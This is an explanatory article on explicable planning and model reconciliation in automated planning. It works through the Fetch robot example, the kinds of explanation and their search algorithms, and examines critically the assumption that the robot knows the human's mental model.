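# Hand-specified human models and the known-model assumption in explicable planning and model reconciliation

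## Background: planning models, explicable plans and explanations as model updates

Explicable planning and model reconciliation are two techniques in automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that computes sequences of actions for reaching a goal. Both address cases where a robot's plan is sensible given its abilities but seems odd to a person watching, because the person has mistaken beliefs about what the robot can or must do. In explicable planning, the robot changes its behaviour to fit the person's expectations, while in model reconciliation it keeps its plan and corrects the person's beliefs. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University developed much of both lines of work, from about 2015 on. Both techniques require the person's beliefs in a form that a planning program can read, and most of the work assumes that someone has already supplied them.

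### Planning models, valid plans and optimal plans

A planning model is a formal description of a task. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) uses a simple and widespread format called STRIPS. A STRIPS model lists facts that can be true or false, such as "the robot is at location 1", and a state of the world is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. Each action has preconditions (facts that must hold before the robot can act), add effects (facts that become true), delete effects (facts that become false) and a cost. The model also includes a starting state and a goal, which is a set of facts that must hold at the end. Researchers usually write these models in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and colleagues created in 1998, mainly for a competition between planning programs.

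If the current state contains all of an action's preconditions, carrying out the action removes its delete effects from the state and then adds its add effects. If any precondition is missing, the action fails.

A plan, written π, is a sequence of actions. It is valid in a model M if each action can run in its turn and the final state contains the goal. Its cost, C(π, M), is the sum of its actions' costs if it is valid in M and infinite otherwise. A plan is optimal in M if no valid plan costs less, and C\*(M) is the cost of an optimal plan. Both quantities depend on the model, so the same plan can be optimal in one model, valid but suboptimal in another and invalid in a third.

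The robot plans with the robot model, M^R. The supplied human model, M^R_h, is a planning model that represents how the person understands the robot. (The earliest model-reconciliation paper writes it as M^H, a symbol that later work reserves for the person's model of their own task.) M^R_h may differ from what the person actually believes, but the definitions below assume that they match.

### Why an optimal plan can look wrong

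*Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) describes a robot that can darken a room by adjusting the blinds, switching off the lights or breaking the bulbs. If the robot cannot easily move about, breaking the bulbs may be its optimal plan, but a person who does not know about the restriction will be baffled. In *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016), an autonomous car changes lanes with sharp, calculated moves. These may well be optimal for a car with superior sensing and steering, but they seem reckless to a passenger who assumes the car has roughly human driving skills.

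The standard worked example comes from Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. Fetch is a mobile robot with a single arm and a torso that goes up and down. Before it drives anywhere it has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso, or it may topple over. The person knows nothing of this. In PDDL the robot's version of the tucking action has the effect `(and (hand-tucked) (crouched))`, since tucking the arm also brings the torso down. The person's version has only `(hand-tucked)`. Here are the three actions that matter, in words:

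| Action | Robot model M^R | Human model M^R_h |
|---|---|---|
| move from A to B | Needs: robot at A, hand tucked, crouched. Effect: robot at B and no longer at A | Needs: robot at A. Effect: the same |
| tuck | Needs nothing. Effect: hand tucked, crouched | Needs nothing. Effect: hand tucked |
| crouch | Needs nothing. Effect: crouched | The same |

The task is to carry a block, b1, from location 1 to location 2. Robot and block both start at location 1, the robot's hand is empty, and the person has the start and the goal right. The robot's optimal plan has four steps:

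pick-up b1 → tuck → move loc1 loc2 → put-down b1

Suppose each action costs 1. In the robot model this plan costs 4, and no lower-cost plan works because the robot cannot move without the tuck. In the human model the plan is also valid and costs 4, but the tuck is unnecessary, so a plan without it delivers the block at a cost of 3. So C(π, M^R) = C\*(M^R) = 4, while C(π, M^R_h) = 4 and C\*(M^R_h) = 3. In this formalism, "looks wrong" means only that the plan costs more than the optimal plan in the human model, here by one action.

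If the person learns only that moving requires a tucked hand, the three-step plan becomes invalid in their model. The four-step plan is then optimal in both models, so it no longer puzzles them. The person still does not know that the robot must crouch, or that tucking makes it crouch.

Chakraborti and colleagues reason that a plan needs no further explanation if it is the best one available to somebody with the same model and the same reasoning ability. This assumes that people can find the lowest-cost plan in their own model. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, suggest a looser test that accepts any plan whose cost is within a fixed margin of the optimum.

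### Two responses to the gap

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, put the conditions for the two responses side by side. An explicable plan π satisfies:

- π is valid in M^R, though it need not be optimal there;
- C(π, M^R_h) ≈ C\*(M^R_h), so that the plan is optimal or nearly so in the human model.

Cost is only one way to measure how close a plan is to what the person expects. Zhang and colleagues had earlier posed the problem as minimising a weighted sum, cost(π) + α · dist(π, π′), where π′ is the plan the person expects and α is the weight given to the distance between the two plans. Kulkarni and colleagues compute distance from the plans themselves. One measure is the share of actions that the two plans do not have in common. For Fetch, the robot's plan and the expected plan share three actions out of four in total, so this distance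 is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. Other measures compare the states that the plans pass through and the links by which one action sets up the next.

Kulkarni and colleagues argue that the plan that is optimal in M^R_h may be impossible for the robot or extremely costly, so the human model can guide the choice of plan but cannot determine it. In the Fetch example, the person expects the robot to pick up, move and put down, but every plan the robot can carry out also includes a tuck. Every valid plan therefore costs at least 4 in the human model, compared with the expected 3, and will seem somewhat odd to the person. The light bulb example is easier, provided the robot can reach the switch at some extra cost.

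Model reconciliation leaves the plan alone and changes the model in which the person judges it. Its conditions are:

- C(π, M^R) = C\*(M^R), so the robot follows a plan that is optimal for itself;
- an explanation E turns the human model into an updated model, M̂ = M^R_h + E;
- C(π, M̂) = C\*(M̂), so the plan is optimal in the updated model as well.

Explicable plans can have a higher cost for the robot than its optimal plan, while explanations require communication. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* chooses the plan and the explanation together to minimise |E| + α · |C(π, M^R) − C\*(M^R)|, where |E| is the number of items in the explanation. The plan must be valid for the robot and optimal in the updated human model. A large α favours the robot's own best plan, with whatever explanation it needs. Lowering α shifts the choice towards plans that need less explaining, which suits a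 robot in a collapsed building with a poor radio link. In the Fetch example, α makes no difference. Without an explanation, the only plan that is optimal in the human model is one the robot cannot execute, so the robot must communicate at least one item.

### A model as a set of items

To compute E, a program must be able to separate a model into its parts, so Chakraborti and colleagues translate each planning model M into a set of statements, Γ(M), with one statement per part. Each statement has one of these forms: the start includes fact f, the goal includes f, action a has precondition f, a has add effect f, a has delete effect f, or a has cost c. For example, "move has precondition hand-tucked" and "move has precondition crouched" are in Γ(M^R), the set for the robot's model, but not in Γ(M^R_h).

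Comparing two models then means comparing two sets. The model difference consists of the items that occur in one set and not in the other. For Fetch there are three:

- **a**: move has precondition hand-tucked;
- **b**: move has precondition crouched;
- **c**: tuck has add effect crouched.

The human model in this example is the robot model with these three items deleted. In other cases, the person may believe in a precondition or an effect that does not exist, and the models can also differ about the starting state instead of the actions. In Sreedharan and colleagues' 2021 article, a robot scouts a damaged building while its commander works from the old blueprint. The commander believes one path is blocked, but it is open, and this single fact about the starting state is enough to explain the robot's route.

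A model reconciliation problem consists of a plan and a pair of models, ⟨π\*, ⟨M^R, M^R_h⟩⟩, where π\* is optimal in the robot model M^R. A solution is a set of edits to the human model M^R_h. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* (Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati, 2022) divides an update into items to add, each in Γ(M^R) but not in Γ(M^R_h), and items to remove, each in Γ(M^R_h) but not in Γ(M^R). Every edit therefore moves the human model towards the robot model. Under this rule, a robot can leave things out but cannot tell the person anything that its own model contradicts.

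The standard for a successful explanation rose slightly. In 2017 an explanation only had to narrow the gap between the plan's cost and the lowest possible cost in the person's model, and an explanation that closed the gap was called complete. The 2021 article's definition requires the plan to be optimal in the updated model. This answers "why this plan?" for every alternative the person could think of, since none has a lower cost in that model. The article also describes a narrower form for a person who asks about one particular alternative, which only has to show that the robot's plan is better than that one.

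### Four kinds of explanation

With three differences, the robot could reveal any of eight sets of items, including none and all. The results for each set, at a cost of 1 per action, are as follows.

| Items revealed | Cost of the robot's plan | Cheapest plan in the updated model | Robot's plan optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 3, without tucking | no |
| a | 4 | 4 | yes |
| b | fails | 4, crouching instead of tucking | no |
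| c | 4 | 3, without tucking | no |
| a, b | fails | 5, tucking and then crouching | no |
| a, c | 4 | 4 | yes |
| b, c | 4 | 4 | yes |
| a, b, c | 4 | 4 | yes |

A **model patch explanation (MPE)** reveals the whole model difference: a, b and c. It takes hardly any computation and always works, because the two models are identical afterwards. For a realistic robot, however, it could be very long, and most of it might be irrelevant to the plan being explained.

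A **plan patch explanation (PPE)** reveals the differences only for actions that occur in the plan. In the Fetch example, all three differences concern move and tuck, which are both in the plan, so the PPE is again a, b and c. A worse weakness is that the PPE omits differences about actions outside the plan. If the person also believed, say, that a conveyor belt could deliver the block in one step, the PPE would not correct this belief, and the robot's plan would still seem too long.

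A **minimally complete explanation (MCE)** is the smallest set of updates that makes the plan optimal in the updated human model. For Fetch, the MCE is item a alone, the precondition about the tucked hand.

The row for "a, b" shows that an MCE can stop working when the person learns another true fact. Suppose the person has heard a and later learns b, that moving also requires crouching. As far as the person knows, tucking does nothing to the torso, so the robot's plan now seems impossible and the best plan seems to need a separate crouch.

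A **minimally monotonic explanation (MME)** guards against this by giving the smallest set of updates that keeps the plan optimal whatever further model differences are later revealed. For Fetch, Chakraborti and colleagues give the MME as b (moving requires crouching) and c (tucking includes a crouch). (They print b for a move from location 2 to location 1, evidently by mistake, since the plan goes the other way.) After learning b and c, the person may think that a plain crouch would have worked in place of the tuck, but that plan would be no better, so the robot's plan is still tied for best. Once a is also revealed, the robot's plan is better than the alternative.

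Sreedharan and colleagues remark in 2021 that the MCE here is not a subset of this MME. However, the table contains a second MME of the same size, consisting of a and c, which does include the MCE. Learning b afterwards changes nothing, because the person already knows that tucking lowers the torso. Minimal explanations need not be unique, and the definitions don't specify which of two equally short ones a person would find easier to follow.

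### Searching for a minimally complete explanation

Nobody can read the MCE off the two models directly, because the effect of an edit depends on which other edits go with it. Item b alone breaks the plan, and b together with c explains it. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore search through models, much as a route planner searches through places:

1. Start at the human model, with an empty explanation.
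2. Take from the queue a model that needed the fewest edits so far.
3. Test whether the robot's plan is optimal in it. If it is, stop and return the edits that led there.
4. Otherwise make new models from it, each by one edit towards the robot model: delete an item that the robot model lacks, or add one that only the robot model has.
5. Put the new models in the queue, leave out any that the search has already examined, and go back to step 2.

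The search tries all models one edit away before any two edits away, so the first explanation it finds is a shortest one. Among models with equally many edits, the algorithm prefers edits that concern an action in the robot's plan or in the plan the person would currently expect, since no other edit can change how the two plans compare. For Fetch, the search tests the unedited human model, finds the lower-cost three-step plan, and generates the models for a, b and c. It stops when it reaches a, after at most four tests.

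Step 3 takes the most computation. Checking that a plan is optimal in a model means showing that no lower-cost plan exists there. This is itself a planning problem, and the search must solve a new one for every model it examines. Each extra difference can double the number of models, so Fetch has 8 and a problem with ten differences can have 1,024. Chakraborti and colleagues also describe an approximate version that replaces the optimality test with three faster checks. First, the plan must be valid in the new model. Second, either the plan must have a lower cost than in the original human model, or the plan the person expected must now fail. Third, each action in the plan must contribute something that a later step or the goal relies on. For Fetch, these checks correctly accept a and reject b and c, but in general a plan can pass all three without being optimal.

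The search for an MME runs in the opposite direction. It starts from the robot model, where the plan is optimal by definition, and removes items one at a time to find the largest set that the robot can withhold, with the plan staying optimal no matter which of those items the person knows. In the Fetch example, the robot can withhold either a or b, but not both, and it can never withhold c. The remaining items form the explanation, which is again either b and c or a and c.

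*Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems* (Sreedharan and Bercher, 2026) describes search over model updates as still the most widely used method. According to the paper, most implementations use breadth-first search, which doesn't estimate which edits are likely to help.

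## What the known-model assumption says and how it entered the field

The definitions of explicable plans and of explanations both start from M^R_h, the supplied human model. The known-model assumption is that the robot has this model and that the model is correct. The earliest work on explicable planning treated the person's model as unavailable. Papers over the next two years introduced the assumption and openly described it as a simplification.

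### Learning people's labels

In 2015 Zhang and colleagues described a person's understanding of a robot as "inherently hidden", difficult to convey, and possibly different from the robot's own model even in how it represents the task. They remarked that a planner that had the person's model would need only a suitable measure of distance between plans. They had no such model, so they tried to predict people's reactions to plans directly.

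The method relies on an idea from psychology, that people make sense of a plan by assigning its steps to larger tasks. A designer lists the possible tasks. People then watch a plan unfold and label each action with the task or tasks it seems to serve, or leave it unlabeled if it seems to serve none. In the evaluation, a plan's explicability is the share of its actions that have a label. People also mark which task they expect next, which gives a separate score for predictability.

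In one example, a rover on a grid of nine locations has to put a resource into a storage area and observe two places. The tasks are "collect", "store" and "observe". The rover drives to a nearby resource and loads it, and an observer labels both actions "collect". The storage area is close, so the observer expects the rover to go there next, but it heads towards one of the places it has to observe. This is surprising but still makes sense, so the observer labels it "observe". Then the rover drives straight back. The observer sees no reason for this and leaves the label empty. Three of the four actions now have a label, so the explicability is 0.75.

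A conditional random field (a statistical model for labelling sequences) learns from many examples like this to label new plans, using features such as the action's name and the facts that hold after it. The planner can then favour plans with few empty labels.

Nobody has to write down the person's beliefs for this to work, although the designer still chooses the list of tasks, and the person has to know the robot's goal. But a label records only that a step was puzzling. The observer of the rover's fourth move might be wrong about the map or about the rover's abilities, and the label would be empty in either case. Labels are therefore enough to help a robot avoid puzzling steps, but not to correct the belief that makes a step puzzling, because the robot would have to know what that belief is.

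### From a hidden model to a supplied one

Kulkarni and colleagues, in a paper first posted in 2016 and later revised, kept the human labels but added a planning model of the human. They write that "the domain modeler constructs" this model, and they treat its optimal plans as the ones the person expects. Test subjects label each action in the robot's plans as explicable or inexplicable. A regression fits the scores from these labels to the measured distances between the robot's plans and the expected ones.

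People in this set-up influence how much each kind of distance counts, but not the model that generates the expected plans. The regression can make up for some errors in that model, since it fits whatever scores people give. However, it cannot add a plan that people expect but the designer's model rules out.

Chakraborti and colleagues needed the model itself, because their explanations are edits to it. In the introduction to their 2017 paper, they concede that the robot has no direct access to the person's model and would have to learn it, and that a learned model might differ from the robot's in form and level of abstraction. They still assume that the model is available in PDDL, because this "allows us to focus on the explanation generation aspects."

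For the learning step, they refer the reader to Zhang and colleagues, whose method produces labels for plan steps. A search through models needs preconditions and effects to edit, so that method could not have supplied the missing input even if it had worked perfectly.

The meaning of the symbol also changed. In 2017, the human model was the human's approximation of the planning problem. By 2021, Sreedharan and colleagues were defining it as the robot's approximation of what the person has in mind. They point out that there is "no PDDL inside the human's head" and that the mental model is "just a copy of the agent's own decision making problem" that the agent attributes to the person. Under this later definition, the human model is a file in the robot, and it can be wrong about the person. As the word "copy" suggests, a researcher usually creates this file by changing parts of the robot's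 model.

In their 2024 book, Sreedharan and colleagues write M^R_h for a person's own model of the robot and add a tilde for the robot's estimate of that model. They apply the distinction unevenly in the chapter on explicable planning. A model that the robot learns from people's feedback gets the tilde because it is an approximation, but a model that a designer constructs from the norms of a domain does not, because they treat it as direct access to the person's model. The designer's model is also an estimate, and it may well be based on less evidence about people than the learned one.

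### What the premise contains

The known-model assumption combines several claims that could be true or false independently. In *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024) list three that they say typically hold, if only implicitly, in model reconciliation: the agent's model is the ground truth, the agent has access to an approximation of the human's model, and both models are deterministic. Whether the agent has access to a model of the human should be considered separately from how accurate that model is. The list also omits the requirement that the two models use the same vocabulary.

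Access means that a planning program can read the person's model before it starts work. This rules out the ordinary case of a robot meeting someone new. Vasileiou and colleagues suggest that the robot could approximate the model from past interactions, or at worst use an empty one. But Sreedharan and colleagues warn in their book that watching people do a task themselves teaches the robot how they see their own abilities, which may have little to do with how they see the robot's. According to the book, an empty model represents a user who thinks every plan is feasible. A robot can always use one, but it may then tell people a good deal that they already know.

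Requiring the supplied model to be accurate is a stronger demand. Vasileiou and colleagues ask only for an approximation, but the definition of a minimally complete explanation doesn't allow for error. Such an explanation guarantees that the plan is optimal in the supplied model after the update. Whether the person also thinks it is the best plan depends on the supplied model matching their own in everything that affects the comparison between plans. The models must still match after the explanation, so the person must take in each item exactly as the program adds it. Chakraborti and colleagues mention in 2017 that the person might instead argue back, and perhaps get the robot to change its own model, but their search algorithm has no step for that.

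The supplied model also has to use the robot's terms. Kulkarni and colleagues give both models the same facts and let only the actions differ, in their names, preconditions, effects or costs. They assume the person knows the starting state and the goal. Sreedharan and colleagues' 2021 article is more flexible about facts, but it pairs every action in one model with an action in the other. If the person has never heard of an action, the designer gives the human model a dummy version whose preconditions can never hold.

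The dummy handles a missing action, but it does not help when a person thinks in larger steps than the robot and treats "deliver the block" as a single act. The 2021 article recognises this difficulty, noting that doctors explain things differently to colleagues and to patients. It refers to later work in which the human model is a simplified robot model with some facts left out, though even that model keeps the robot's terms for the remaining facts. The 2024 book treats shared vocabulary as a separate assumption, which is hard to satisfy when the robot has learned its own internal representations.

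Determinism, the third item on Vasileiou and colleagues' list, can mean two things. In a deterministic planning model, each action has a single outcome, so a designer cannot express the belief that a gripper sometimes drops things. But they also object to presuming that the agent has a "deterministic grasp of the human model", which concerns how certain the robot is about the person's model. A robot could be unsure which of several models a person holds even if each model is deterministic.

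Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) relax that certainty with an annotated model, in which some items are marked as possibly present. In one of their examples, the robot is unsure about four items in a commander's picture of a damaged building and the robot inside it, which gives 2⁴ = 16 candidate models. The method still assumes that one of the sixteen is right, so the robot has to know that any disagreement lies only in those four items. Vasileiou and colleagues attach a weight to each statement in the human model, with higher weights for more certain statements. The weights can represent a robot that is fairly sure, but not certain, that a person knows about the crouch. However, whoever supplies the model must also supply a weight for every statement.

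Finally, the robot's own model counts as correct. Vasileiou and colleagues find this reasonable because the explanation comes from the robot's side. Sreedharan and colleagues had already written in 2021 that the robot model "need not be the ground truth", but that a robot can only explain in terms of what it takes to be true. Further dialogue, they add, might show that the robot is the one that needs correcting.

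However, their formal definition allows corrections only to the human model. If a faulty sensor reports a blocked corridor as open, the resulting explanation can replace a commander's correct belief with the sensor's error. According to *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025), earlier methods have typically treated either the robot or the person as the expert, although neither is likely to start with a complete model of the task.

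### Reasons for assuming the model

In 2017, Chakraborti and colleagues justified the assumption as a way to work out how to explain first and leave learning the human model to other research. This was reasonable, because it is hard to see how anyone could have defined a shortest explanation, or compared different kinds of explanation, without holding the human model fixed. Sreedharan and colleagues defended the assumption similarly in 2021, as a first step towards formalising the process, but said that it is "hard to achieve in practice".

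Dividing the work between estimating the human model and generating explanations is useful only if the results can eventually be combined. Generating explanations requires a full list of PDDL items, but Chakraborti and colleagues themselves expected that a learned model might look quite different. Four years later, the 2021 article still placed estimating the mental model outside its scope and described learning such models as an area it had left "mostly untouched". This defence therefore supports conclusions about what an algorithm does once it has a human model, but gives no reason to think that anybody can obtain one.

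Kulkarni and colleagues give a more practical argument in their introduction. They write that there is generally a clear expectation of how to perform a task in factories, mission planning and households, and that a designer can construct the human model from the relevant norms or protocols. The argument is most convincing for a factory with written procedures and trained staff. It is weaker for observers who are not experts and whose understanding of the robot is noisy or incomplete, yet they recommend explicable planning for these observers too, who are the least likely to know the protocol.

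A norm also does not specify a planning model. It describes how a task should go, while a planning model lists preconditions and effects, and several models can lead to the same expected behaviour. For example, the Fetch robot must tuck its arm and lower its torso before driving. Suppose the norm for carrying a block is to pick it up, move and put it down. A person who knows nothing about tucking the arm or lowering the torso will expect that plan, and so will a person who knows that tucking lowers the torso but not that driving requires either. A designer who knows only the norm therefore cannot tell which of these models an observer has.

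Suppose the designer models the second person, but the first is the one watching. The supplied model now allows two equally short explanations, "moving requires a tucked hand" and "moving requires crouching", and the program may pick the one about crouching. The person watching doesn't know that tucking lowers the torso, so that explanation alone makes a plan that seemed slightly wasteful seem impossible, even though the supplied model predicted their expectations perfectly.

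This problem is less serious for explicable planning, where the human model is mainly used to generate expected plans. If two models generate the same expected plans, it may not matter much which one the designer writes down. Norms therefore support Kulkarni and colleagues' use of the human model better than they support its use in model reconciliation.

In their 2024 book, Sreedharan and colleagues repeat the argument from norms and add the case of search and rescue, where the robot and the human may start with the same model but diverge as the robot's better sensors pick up new information. This is probably the best-founded of the defences, because the robot can keep the original blueprint and a record of what it has since discovered, which gives it real evidence about the person's beliefs. But the defence covers only differences that come from the robot's discoveries. In the example with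 sixteen candidate models, the commander wrongly thinks that two paths are unusable and does not know that the robot cannot use its hands, which a building's blueprint would not show. The robot would also lose track of the commander's model as soon as somebody else reported a collapsed wall to the commander.

Both Kulkarni and colleagues and the 2024 book also say that most deployed products already contain some model of what users expect, though neither gives an example at that point. The claim is plausible, and it shows that designers can write such models and find them useful, but not that the models are right. In a footnote to the Fetch example, the 2021 article calls generic user models a common problem in deployed software, because they describe an average user and lack system details that only experts would know.

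The book's preface suggests, as a cautionary example, that early versions of Tesla's driving assistant seemed to rely on an unrealistic expectation that drivers could return to full alertness and take over when the system ran into trouble. The preface links this expectation to catastrophic failures. Although it concerned what people can do, while M^R_h concerns what people believe about the machine, it was still an assumption about users built into a deployed product.

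### How later work describes the premise

Researchers in the field have acknowledged the assumption. In their survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) say that the original work took the mental model as known, and that much of the research since then has tried to relax the assumptions about it. Some of that research allows for uncertainty about the model, some estimates it from the alternative plans that users propose, and some allows for users who cannot plan as well as the program.

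Chakraborti and colleagues also suggest in the survey that an explicit human model may be unnecessary. They reason that an explanation consists of information about the robot's model, and that the human model only helps to filter out what the person doesn't need to hear. On this view, a robot with a poor human model can still give explanations that are accurate to its own model, but it may include details the person doesn't need or omit ones they do.

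The 2024 book is blunter than the early papers in counting the premise that the human model is "known exactly upfront" among its strong assumptions. It devotes a chapter to robots with progressively less information about the person. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) call the premise "not realistic" in their field because people would find it cumbersome to provide their entire mental model.

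The assumption is still in use, however. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) covers systems that combine discrete steps with continuously changing quantities. Its method fixes in advance the two ways the human model may differ from the agent's. The human may not know that some location is inaccessible, and may not know the correct continuous dynamics. The method repeatedly takes a plan from the human model, explains why it fails in the agent's model, and updates the human model, until the human model has no plans left. The paper describes "the human" as producing each plan and accepting each correction, but the program finds the candidate paths by searching a graph.

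## What the proofs establish about a supplied model

The theoretical results on model reconciliation start from a plan and two planning models, and the proofs do not depend on where the supplied human model came from. One can test the scope of each result by keeping the supplied model fixed, changing what the person actually believes, and checking which guarantees still hold.

### Completeness and monotonicity

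Write D for the model difference between M^R and M^R_h, and M^R_h + S for the human model after the robot has revealed the items in a set S. An explanation E is then a subset of D. Chakraborti and colleagues define two properties that E may have:

- E is **complete** if the robot's plan is optimal in the updated model, so that C(π\*, M^R_h + E) = C\*(M^R_h + E).
- E is **monotonic** if the plan is optimal whatever else comes to light, so that C(π\*, M^R_h + S) = C\*(M^R_h + S) for every S with E ⊆ S ⊆ D.

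The published definition of monotonicity leaves out the bound S ⊆ D. As printed, it covers every model that departs from M^R_h in at least the ways E does, including models with arbitrary false additions. Hardly any explanation could meet that definition, since a person who knew the whole robot model could still pick up a false belief that ruled out the plan. The bound is clearly intended, because the search for an MME, which starts from the robot model and edits it towards M^R_h, only considers models between the two, and the 2024 book by Sreedharan and colleagues describes the property as protection against "additional information about the robot model".

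The main propositions are easy to prove from these definitions. An explanation always exists because the full model patch explanation always works. Sreedharan and colleagues (2022) remark that a program can therefore, in constant time, determine whether an explanation exists.

An MCE is never larger than an MME. Every monotonic explanation is also complete (the case S = E), so the MME is a complete explanation, and the MCE is the smallest of those.

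A later update can undo an MCE because learning another true fact can make the plan look worse. Learning a precondition makes a plan look harder to carry out, and learning an effect can make it look easier. Someone who learns about a precondition before the effect that satisfies it will think the plan is impossible until they learn the effect. The Fetch robot's plan, for example, looks impossible to a person who knows that moving requires a tucked hand (item a) and then learns that it also requires crouching (item b), but doesn't know that tucking lowers the torso (item c).

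MMEs are not unique because different items can justify the same step. The person needs some reason for the tuck. Item a gives one directly, and b and c together give another. The explanation must include c in any case, or b could later upset the plan, so adding either a or b completes the set. The 2021 article by Sreedharan and colleagues extends the point to MCEs. It also mentions an earlier study in which people sometimes interpreted theoretically equivalent explanations differently, with a preference for those about the effects of actions. The theory cannot express that preference when every edit has the same weight, although a designer could weight the edits differently.

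One proposition concerns a person who expects a costlier plan than the robot's because they think the robot's plan won't work. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that showing them it does work is necessary but not sufficient, because other errors in the human model may still make some third plan look better. The 2022 paper by Sreedharan and colleagues describes how this can happen. If the robot reveals an effect that makes its plan valid, the same effect may seem to enable an even shorter plan to a person who doesn't know about the extra preconditions that rule that plan out. A program that must find the shortest explanation therefore cannot settle validity first and deal with optimality afterwards.

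The same paper proves that deciding whether an explanation of exactly k items exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Problems in this class involve deciding whether there is some X such that a quick check succeeds for every Y. Here X is a set of edits and Y is a possible shorter plan. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, the explanation problem is harder than finding a plan no longer than the given one, but easier than planning with no limit on length.

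Sreedharan and Bercher turn the problem into a game between two planning agents. A leader chooses the edits and executes the robot's plan, and a follower wins if that plan fails or if a shorter one exists. They prove that solving the game yields only valid explanations and finds one whenever one of the required size exists. (They also call the second property completeness, but here the term describes the procedure, not the explanation.) The follower looks for shorter plans only in the updated supplied model, so the proof doesn't cover any objection the person has that this model doesn't generate.

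### A person who knows one thing more

Suppose the designer has supplied the usual Fetch model, in which the person knows none of a, b and c, but the actual person already thinks that moving requires crouching, perhaps because they once saw the robot lower its torso before driving off. Ho and Tran (2022), in *On Model Reconciliation*, give this kind of mismatch as a reason to doubt the known-model assumption, since a person may update their model without the robot's knowledge. The table compares the supplied model with the actual person, at a cost of 1 per action.

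| Items revealed | In the supplied model | For the person who already believes b |
|---|---|---|
| none | plan costs 4, best plan costs 3 | plan fails, best plan costs 4 |
| a | plan is optimal | plan fails, best plan costs 5 |
| c | plan costs 4, best plan costs 3 | plan is optimal |
| b, c | plan is optimal | plan is optimal |
| a, c | plan is optimal | plan is optimal |

The program computes the MCE from the supplied model and tells the person a (that moving requires a tucked hand). The explanation is true, and the program has proved it complete. But the person now believes that the robot must be both tucked and crouched to move, and that tucking does nothing to the torso. They expect the robot to pick up the block, tuck, crouch, move and put the block down. The robot leaves out the crouch, so they expect the move to fail.

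The person was also puzzled before the explanation, but for a different reason from the one the supplied model predicts. In that model, the tuck is merely unnecessary. The actual person thought the robot should have prepared for the move by crouching instead of tucking its arm. After the explanation, they think it should have done both. They needed to hear c, that tucking lowers the torso, and c alone is their MCE. So each of the two models has a different one-item explanation, which is provably minimal for that model and fails in the other.

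Both two-item MMEs still work. The actual person's model is M^R_h + {b}, so telling them E produces M^R_h + (E ∪ {b}). The set E ∪ {b} contains E and lies within D, so it is one of the sets S that the definition of monotonicity covers. The definition is meant for facts that people learn after an explanation, but it also covers facts they knew beforehand, because a set has no order. The MME consisting of b and c is partly redundant, since this person already knows b.

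It follows that a designer who is unsure whether a person knows some true fact should leave it out of the supplied model, provided the robot gives MMEs. The guarantee then holds either way, at the cost of a possibly longer explanation. MCEs offer no such safe choice: in the table, leaving b out is exactly what causes the failure. (Some later methods take the uncertainty into account explicitly and seek explanations that work for a whole set of candidate models.)

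### Beliefs outside the model difference

The protection does not extend beyond D. The following example is invented for illustration. Suppose the supplied model correctly records that the person is missing a, b and c. But the person also believes that the gripper opens when the arm folds, so that tucking makes the robot drop whatever it is holding. In planning notation, this belief is the item "tuck has delete effect holding-b1". The robot model does not contain this item, and the supplied model omits it because the designer never thought of it.

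Suppose the robot gives an MME, say b and c. The person accepts that the robot has to crouch and that tucking will make it crouch. In the plan as they now understand it, the robot picks up the block, drops it when it tucks its arm, drives to location 2 and tries to put down a block it no longer has. The same problem remains with the other MME and with the full model patch explanation, which reveals every difference represented in the program. After the full explanation, the two models are identical in the program's representation, so it has nothing left to explain.

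This failure is unavoidable under the definitions, because every permitted edit adds or removes an item of D, and the belief about the gripper is not in D. The program would first have to learn of the belief from the person.

A missing true belief can do the same damage as a false one. In the earlier case, the designer wrongly assumes that the person knows c, so the program may reveal only b. D then contains just a and b, so that explanation is an MME as well as an MCE. Overestimating what the person knows can therefore make even a monotonic explanation fail, while underestimating it only makes the explanation longer.

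The person's agreement at the end doesn't show that the supplied model was right, as an example from Ho and Tran illustrates. Block a is on top of block b, and the robot has to get b on top of a. The human's model lacks one precondition each for stacking a block, picking one up from the table and unstacking one from another. The robot corrects the first two, after which the human accepts its four-step plan. But the human still doesn't know that the robot can unstack a block only from the block it is sitting on. This gap comes out only when a new task, putting a block c onto b, leads the human to propose an impossible plan. Completeness and monotonicity are likewise properties of an explanation for one plan, and the next plan may depend on a part of the person's model that nobody has yet had reason to examine.

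### A person who plans as well as the program

Even a perfectly accurate supplied model would be enough only if the person could also find the best plan in it. Chakraborti and colleagues assume the person can. In their 2024 book, Sreedharan and colleagues concede that people are not necessarily perfectly rational decision-makers, but say that studies have found the explanations useful in many scenarios.

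The assumption is harmless for Fetch's four-step plan, but in general it is a strong one. Lin, Olz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification*, analysed how hard it is to verify that a given plan is optimal, and Sreedharan and Bercher cite the problem as coNP-complete. Roughly, one better plan is enough to refute optimality, but nobody knows a comparably short way to confirm, in every case, that no better plan exists. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* notes that optimal planning is undecidable for systems that mix discrete steps with continuous change, so no algorithm can handle every case. It also calls the need for optimal plans in explanations questionable.

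People who plan less well than the program can need either less explanation than the theory predicts or more. Someone who never thinks of leaving out the tuck has no objection to Fetch's plan and needs no explanation. Someone else may hold exactly the robot's model and still not see why a long plan is the best one. D is then empty, so every explanation is empty too, and the framework cannot help this person. Yet the field's 2020 survey, *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making*, names people's inferential limitations alongside model differences as the root cause of the need for explanation.

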